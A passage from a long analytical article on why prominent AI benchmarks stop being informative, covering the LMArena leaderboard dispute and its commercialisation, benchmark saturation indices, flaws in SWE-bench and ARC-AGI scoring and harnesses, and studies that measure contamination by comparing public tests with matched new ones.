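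The same formula shows how much the simulated gain depends on the spread the researchers assumed. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only 27.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers and promised some changes, but disputed much of the paper, including the simulated gain of 100 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily, so the result had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best rating by around 11 points, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

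The estimate of 11 points is plausible. In November 2026, a model with 4,255 votes had a margin of error of 10 points, or a standard error of about 5. With 3,000 votes the standard error would be about 6, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. But this covers only the gain from luck. Arena defended the rest by saying that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is reasonable if visitors' votes measure quality well, which critics of the leaderboard doubt.

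Arena also made these points:

- The ratings of the identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, so their difference was within the expected noise.
- The 112% gain came from ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, and says nothing about the live site.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's official statistics, and the researchers' figure of 8.8% had left out open-weight models such as Llama.
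- Any developer could submit as many private variants as the site had capacity for, and large companies submitted more because they developed more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.
- The policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.
- The site showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

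The objection about noise is correct, as the calculation above suggests. The objection about ArenaHard is partly right. Singh and colleagues used it because its results correlate at 98.6% with the live rankings, but that correlation could weaken once a developer trains on this kind of question.

The dispute about open models is mostly about which models count as open. The paper's current figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

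The two sides still disagree most about whether all developers had the same opportunity. Arena's rules may have allowed everyone to test many variants, but Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they complained about something else. Four of Cohere's tests were part of their investigation. Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests its existing policy had not made this clear.

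Arena also announced that it would mark which models had been retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. If the developer had used the first 2,000 votes to choose which variant to release, another 2,000 would roughly halve the error due to luck. The label would have applied to Meta, which tested 27 variants, but not to Google, which tested ten.

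Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the scores of all private variants, with no option to withdraw them, and suggested a limit of three variants per developer at a time. Arena promised neither in its reply, and said that it had always published results only for models available to the public.

### From university project to company

The leaderboard was becoming a business during this dispute. Google's data science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI had funded it with grants and donations, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish newspaper report based on Bloomberg's coverage. In April 2025 its founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the University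 of California's investment office led the first funding round a month later.

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. When it announced its second funding round in January 2026, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with (LMArena, 2026). It shortened its name to Arena later that month. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (UA.News) described a third round in October.

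| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It presents itself as a neutral third party, and none of the evidence described here suggests that it has changed a rating for a customer. OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten in late November 2026, which would be surprising if customers could buy a high ranking.

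Another problem could arise even if everyone is honest. Arena sells developers detailed analyses of their models, based on feedback from the same community whose votes decide the ranking. Developers that buy these analyses can learn more about the voters' tastes than those that don't.

Bansal and Maini ran an experiment on a similar problem, in which a company both supplies training data and judges the resulting models. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time. In rating points, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 behind when Claude judged.

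The judges in this experiment were AI models standing in for human experts, and the developers had trained directly on the judges' answers. Arena's customers get a much weaker signal from a much larger crowd, so the effect there is probably smaller. Bansal and Maini suggested that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to the developers they assess.

Arena is still prominent in late 2026. Constantin wrote in June that every major AI developer used it, although the four companies' September announcements had five benchmarks in common and none was an Arena rating. Arena's voters don't always prefer newer models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, mainly for coding and other multi-step work. In late November it was 30th in the overall ranking with 1482 points, while the older Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1503. On Arena's separate leaderboard for building websites, where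 visitors judge finished work, the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 was first.

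## Why does a prominent benchmark stop being informative?

Most benchmarks have a highest possible score, so they can become saturated. Chatbot Arena is an exception because its ratings have no maximum, so a better model can always get a higher one.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common saturation is among 60 text-only benchmarks, drawing mainly on 61 model cards and technical reports that large developers published since January 2022. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest achievable score and no longer reliably distinguish those models. The highest achievable score is usually unknown, so the paper uses the best score so far instead. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models can all outperform people and still differ from one another.

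Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models score about the same but far below the maximum. A new kind of model may later outscore them.

### The saturation index

The researchers express saturation as a number between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth-best score (both as fractions of 1) and n the number of questions:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

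SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If a model answers a share s of the questions correctly, the variance of its result on a single question is s(1 − s). Dividing this by the number of questions gives the variance of the model's score. The variance of the gap between the two models' scores is the sum of their variances, and its square root, SE, is the typical size of a gap due to chance. R is the observed gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

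The unusual term is n_eff, the effective number of questions. If α were 1, every question would count fully. With the default of 0.5, a 400-question test counts as if it had 20. The researchers chose this default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If every question counted fully, the largest tests would have almost no chance error, and even tiny gaps in scores would make them look unsaturated.

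Suppose the best model scores 0.90 on a test with 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 0.88. The two variances are 0.09 and 0.1056, which add up to 0.1956.

- With the default, n_eff is 20, SE is √(0.1956/20) ≈ 0.099, R is 0.02/0.099 ≈ 0.20, and the index is about 0.96.
- If every question counts fully, n_eff is 400, SE is about 0.022, R is about 0.90, and the index is about 0.44.

The same scores therefore count as very high saturation under the default setting and moderate saturation under full counting. For the index to fall below 0.7, the fifth-best model would have to trail by more than 6 points under the default, but 1.3 points would be enough under full counting.

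Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on this choice. When they counted every question fully, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category (out of five). Their ranking is therefore much more reliable than any count of how many benchmarks are saturated.

They also give the index for some individual benchmarks. LiveBench's creators update it regularly to limit contamination, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

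| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The top models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500 but only about 79% on LiveBench, yet LiveBench has the higher index. The formula doesn't account for how far scores are from the maximum, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation.

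The default also makes the index a poor test of whether two models differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, R is 1.23, below the 1.96 that the researchers require for a statistically reliable difference. But they are right to describe the exam as good for distinguishing models, because the gap is almost nine times the chance error when all 2,500 questions are counted.

### Which benchmarks last longer

Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks by the default index. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed several properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

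The result for the number of questions follows partly from the formula for the index. With the same scores of 0.90 and 0.88, a test with 40,000 questions has an index of 0.66 instead of 0.96. More questions make small differences easier to detect, but the study can't show that large tests resist saturation in any other way.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The researchers cite the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of lasting tests, but these have since become much less informative. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, about level with earlier records, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

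Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Saturation is also the wrong measure for judging secrecy, because secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, and a private benchmark will still saturate once models can answer its questions.

If competition saturates benchmarks, the most frequently reported ones should be the most saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found almost no relationship between saturation and how often a benchmark appeared in technical reports (a correlation of 0.05). This is only weak evidence against the idea, because a benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them to enter the study. The comparison is therefore mostly between popular benchmarks and very popular ones.

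### Why the scores bunch together

The index measures how close the top scores are, but the reason for the closeness determines what we should conclude from it.

A benchmark may stop being informative because models have acquired the ability it tests. In that case, they should do just as well on new questions of the same kind, and the benchmark has served its purpose. If the questions instead leaked into the training data, scores should drop on new questions of equal difficulty.

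If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. The best models' scores will stop improving around that level, and a model that scores well above it has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

Developers may also lose interest in a test that still works. Anthropic left Terminal-Bench 4.0 out of its table for Claude Fable 5.2, although the best score the four companies had reported in September 2026 was only 57.9%.

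These causes can operate together, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't separate them. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is unusual because the company that helped create it later investigated what had gone wrong.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 problems (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). More than a third came from Django, one of its 12 projects. The model must write a fix for each problem without seeing the tests used for grading. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. A model gets credit only if all of them pass.

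Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail. To remove such cases, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed review, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

Within ten weeks, Anthropic was using the new set to claim a lead, and in 2025 it became one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to problems with the test.

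It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too strict. One problem from the code-checking tool Pylint could be passed only by a solution containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't ask for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single fault, but the tests covered two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time.
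- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI had picked hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. If these were impossible to pass and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models were less than 3 points below that.

Scores rose past that point. Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, which means it failed only 15 of the 500 problems. Unless Vals AI had repaired the 82 flawed problems, the model must have passed at least 67 of them. One possible explanation is contamination, which OpenAI had found in models from three companies. But a strong model might also guess a missing name from the conventions in the surrounding code, and some of the flawed problems may have been merely hard, since OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible".

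On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Four days earlier, Willison had called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI companies love to list. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still offers results on the 484 problems that work on its own systems.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

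OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them to be broken. Software engineers, five to each task, separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and in July 2026 it retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it. This probably helps explain why DeepSWE was the coding test that the four companies had in common in September.

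The errors in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower scores. Strict tests and missing requirements make a good model look worse, while weak tests let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. If no model could pass the other broken tasks, the maximum score would be between 75% and 77%. The best model had already scored above that, so at least some of those tasks were passable.

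The broken tasks can't explain the 57-point rise, because they were in the benchmark from the beginning. A benchmark with broken tasks can still show progress while scores are low. It stops being informative once the leading models have solved most of the sound tasks, because their ranking then depends largely on the broken ones. By then, the benchmark is also at its most prominent, and companies are competing over the last few points.

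Both benchmarks took their tasks from existing projects, which made it easy to produce hundreds of them. OpenAI says the errors arose because programmers wrote the original descriptions and tests for one another, often during long discussions, rather than as self-contained exam questions. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. Even if the tests were perfect, a project's maintainers might still reject code that passed them.

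### ARC-AGI and preparation

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to be hard to prepare for. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering old tasks shouldn't help much.

ARC Prize also controls who sees the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, describes three sets for version 2. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. A semi-private set of 120 tasks is used for intermediate scores. ARC Prize has to send these tasks to companies' models over the internet, so it accepts some risk of a leak. Another 120 tasks, used for the final competition scores, stay fully private.

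Despite these precautions, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 4% to 95% in roughly 18 months. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task.

ARC Prize thinks preparation explains part of the rise in scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark's third version, states that models had overfitted to the first two, "either incidentally or intentionally". This means they had learned what ARC-AGI tasks are like, in addition to any general skill.

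One model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, without naming ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each number stands for, yet this model used the right colours in its reasoning. The model may have seen only the practice tasks that ARC Prize publishes, so this doesn't show that it had seen any of the private ones. Knowing the colours is also unlikely to add many points.

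Practising on similar tasks may also be less effective than it sounds. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes training an open model on artificial ARC-like puzzles from 72 programs. On new puzzles from the same programs, the number of correct answers rose from 14 to 148 out of 240. On real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it went from 9 to 8 out of 47. The model had learned the style of one set of programs. A large developer with more computing power and more varied puzzles might do much better, so the experiment doesn't refute ARC Prize's suspicion. But it shows that training on puzzles that resemble a test's can fail to improve results on the test itself.

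ARC Prize concluded that keeping tasks secret is not enough if they resemble the public ones. It argues in its paper that private tasks must differ in kind from anything developers can practise on.

### A new version made of games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The model gets no instructions and has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games, while no leading model reached 1%.

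The scoring rule rewards efficiency. On each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would also score below 100%. OpenAI estimated from game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

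Early models did badly because they didn't understand the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes GPT-5.5 mistaking a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. The scores below are for ARC Prize's standard harness. The Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's commentary on the GPT-5.6 release, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
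|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at the benchmark's launch) | by March | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 |

The squared rule makes such a rise steeper, since a model that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score, but it's probably not the main reason for the rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The models improved mostly by learning to solve games they had previously failed.

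ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to better logical reasoning. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 5 was also the first model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format was published, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

The best available check is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in an unusual way, it scored below Opus 4.8. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on games of this type. But the result is suggestive at most, because the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty and scoring, and one unusual game is little evidence.

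### Two harnesses, two answers

The standard harness gives every model the same simple setup. After each action, it deletes the model's private reasoning and keeps only the moves and the brief notes the model chose to write. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

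OpenAI reran the test with two features of its ordinary service. One preserves the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score came from the semi-private games. Even with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

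Chollet responded that a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He conceded that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, and asked only that developers report the settings and costs clearly. There is good reason to ban custom harnesses, since in an earlier test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that people had built a harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

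ARC Prize itself ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's features for preserving reasoning and summarising. Both columns cover the semi-private games, and the rows show how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
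| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the standard harness. Most of its failures with the standard harness were therefore probably due to lost memory. The benchmark was saturated with the Provider Adapter but far from saturated with the standard harness.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its customers can use. News reports mixed the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and admitted that TNW had also published it. The comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

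*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site about December's competition results, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter. The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%. ARC Prize had already said in September that it didn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. The organization is working on ideas for the next version.

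### How long does a benchmark last?

Scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 rose similarly, with no change of harness to complicate the comparison. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark came out in July 2025, and that 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI rounds this to 98% and says the benchmark has reached its ceiling.

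The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would correspond to about 9% on the rest.

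| Benchmark | Early best score (%) | Later best score (%) | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0 | 80.9 | 16 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3 | 80.3 | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 4 | 95 | about 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) | 0.37 | 62.7 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5 | 97.6 | 14 months |

Older benchmarks took longer to reach their ceilings. MATH, a set of competition problems, came out in March 2021, and the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. Models took about four years to reach 99% on MATH-500, a selection of these problems. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond in November 2023, and the best score was close to the ceiling less than three years later. The climbs on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 took a year and a half or less.

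But famous examples exaggerate the change, because the tests that make news are the ones models master in a few months. Humanity's Last Exam is older than ARC-AGI-2, yet its best score in the September 2026 tables was only 65.0%. The old benchmarks that people still discuss are also the ones that lasted. Any test from 2019 that models mastered within a year had probably disappeared from developers' reports before Akhtar and colleagues began collecting them.

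Launch scores can also be misleadingly low. If designers keep only the tasks that current models failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck, so the same models will score slightly higher when they try again.

Finding out whether newer benchmarks saturate faster would require measuring the saturation of many benchmarks at regular intervals after their release and comparing the results by release year. Akhtar and colleagues have only one measurement per benchmark, and they recommend collecting scores continuously. Very difficult tests probably saturate sooner than they used to, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

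Public attention can shift to a newer benchmark even before scores on the old one level off. ARC-AGI-2 was most prominent in 2025, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI reported ARC-AGI results in their model cards. ARC-AGI-3 replaced it in the headlines in March 2026, while the older test was still separating models. In July, Alberto recalled how hard ARC-AGI-2 had seemed a year and a half earlier and found its chart almost identical to that of the first version. Later that month, The Decoder gave Opus 5's ARC-AGI-2 result one sentence in an article about ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's own article on GPT-6 Astra in September did not include an ARC-AGI-2 score.

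## How far do scores on prominent benchmarks overstate ability?

A rising score can reflect better ability, preparation for the test, or both. To separate them, researchers write a new test of the same ability, run the same models on both tests with the same harness, and compare the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the calculation for a model m:

gap(m) = score of m on the public test − score of m on a matched control test

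Researchers can estimate how much a benchmark score overstates a model's ability by comparing it with the model's score on unreleased tasks of the same kind. The gap is a fair estimate of the gain specific to the benchmark only if the two tests are equally hard.

Suppose a public test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, the new test has 60 easy and 40 hard, and no developer has prepared for either. Model A correctly answers 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and model B correctly answers 90% and 20%.

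| | Public test (%) | New test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86 | 77 | 9 |
| Model B | 76 | 62 | 14 |

The extra hard questions explain both gaps, but the gaps could be mistaken for signs that both developers had trained on the public test, B's more than A's. An easier new test can instead hide the effect of leaked answers. With 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, A would score 90.5%. If leaked answers had raised its public score from 86% to 90.5%, the gap would be zero.

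Researchers can compare the difficulty of the two tests by giving both to people who have seen neither, or to models older than the public test. If either group does equally well on both, the tests are probably about equally hard.

### Early replications: images and school arithmetic

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image benchmark on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the photo site the originals came from, and followed the original labelling instructions. Models scored 11–14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop.

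The ranking hardly changed. The new scores followed a simple rule:

new score ≈ 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the old test scores about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 70% scores about 57.5%, so a 10-point lead grows to about 11. If researchers had made progress mainly by fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost part of their lead. Recht and colleagues conceded that tuning might have raised every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison couldn't detect.

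Recht and colleagues suspected that the images in their new test were harder than those in the original. Paid annotators had judged whether each image showed a certain object, and the share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the selection frequencies of the original test. When they instead used the images with the highest frequencies, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

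*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why the matching had failed. Only about ten annotators had seen each image, so the measured frequencies depended partly on luck. Flickr contains many unclear images, and some of them got high frequencies by chance. Similarly, if you flip a large pile of fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time and look just like two-headed coins until you flip them more.

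Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. By that estimate, unequal difficulty caused more than two thirds of the drop, even though researchers had tried to prevent it.

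*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) has better checks that its new problems are comparable to the old ones. The team commissioned 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, called GSM1k, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Nineteen people who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

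The new problems were therefore no harder and perhaps slightly easier, so preparation or leaked questions probably caused any large drop. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models lost little or nothing. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems tended to lose more accuracy, although the relationship was moderate.

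Zhang and colleagues stressed that the overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size, so it had learned much more than a list of answers.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 study in which researchers wrote a new benchmark to match a public question-answering one and required it to pass four statistical checks of similarity. Of the 20 models tested, some scored up to 16 points higher on the public benchmark than on the new one.

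### New mathematics competitions

School competitions provide new problems every year, and human contestants' results show how hard each year's problems were. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses both facts to compare models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Their method assumes that contestants at the same position in the human ranking are equally good in both years. If students who beat 90% of the other contestants scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 (made-up numbers), a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models did better than expected on AIME 2024, often by 10–20%. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, exceeded its expected score by about 40%.

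The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues think developers are less likely to have HMMT problems in their training data because the tournament is less prominent. This is some of the best evidence that prominence itself inflates scores, since both tests are competition mathematics and both comparisons adjust for difficulty. But it isn't conclusive, because each contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

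New competition problems sometimes resemble ones already online. Researchers found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy, so the overlap probably made little difference to the results.

A new edition of a contest is also a held-out test only for models that existed before it took place. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, well above the top 1% of human contestants. But OpenAI released GPT-5 half a year after both contests, so its training data could have included the problems. AIME 2025 also became the most popular benchmark of 2025, which made it a target for developers. Anyone who relies on new contests therefore has to keep replacing them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena has since added AIME 2026, HMMT February 2026 and the 2026 American olympiad.

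### Coding tests and private tests

LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It collects problems and their publication dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. Comparing that score with the model's score on older problems also requires checking whether the two sets are equally hard, because difficulty may vary from month to month.

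*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming tasks. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32–62.5%. Difficulty may again explain part of this, since a task with many near-copies on the internet is probably fairly ordinary.

Developers have acknowledged the problem. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a note about "evidence of memorization" on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that both companies kept reporting the scores.

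*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the most recent coding evidence. It repeats two earlier experiments on Chinese models. One uses MaxxBench, which consists of 89 DeepSWE tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as a rule that file names must be lowercase.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSWE tasks (%) | 75.8 | 83.8 |
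| Modified tasks (%) | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

These drops are large, but an extra requirement can make a task harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original. The drops are therefore best read as an upper estimate of the benchmark-specific gain.

The other experiment looks for signs that a model has learned the contents of Terminal-Bench 4.0's hidden tests. While working on 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned a hidden requirement on nine of them, compared with one for the older Kimi K3. When asked to list the instructions for 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro included a hidden requirement on 34 and Kimi K3 on six. For a task that involves writing a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

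That example is weaker than it looks, because music textbooks give ranges for choir voices and the model might have relied on those. An AI judge also did the counting. The difference between the two Kimi models is harder to explain by good guessing, although the newer one may be better at anticipating what a test will check. The experiment measures exposure but doesn't show how many points it added to the models' scores.

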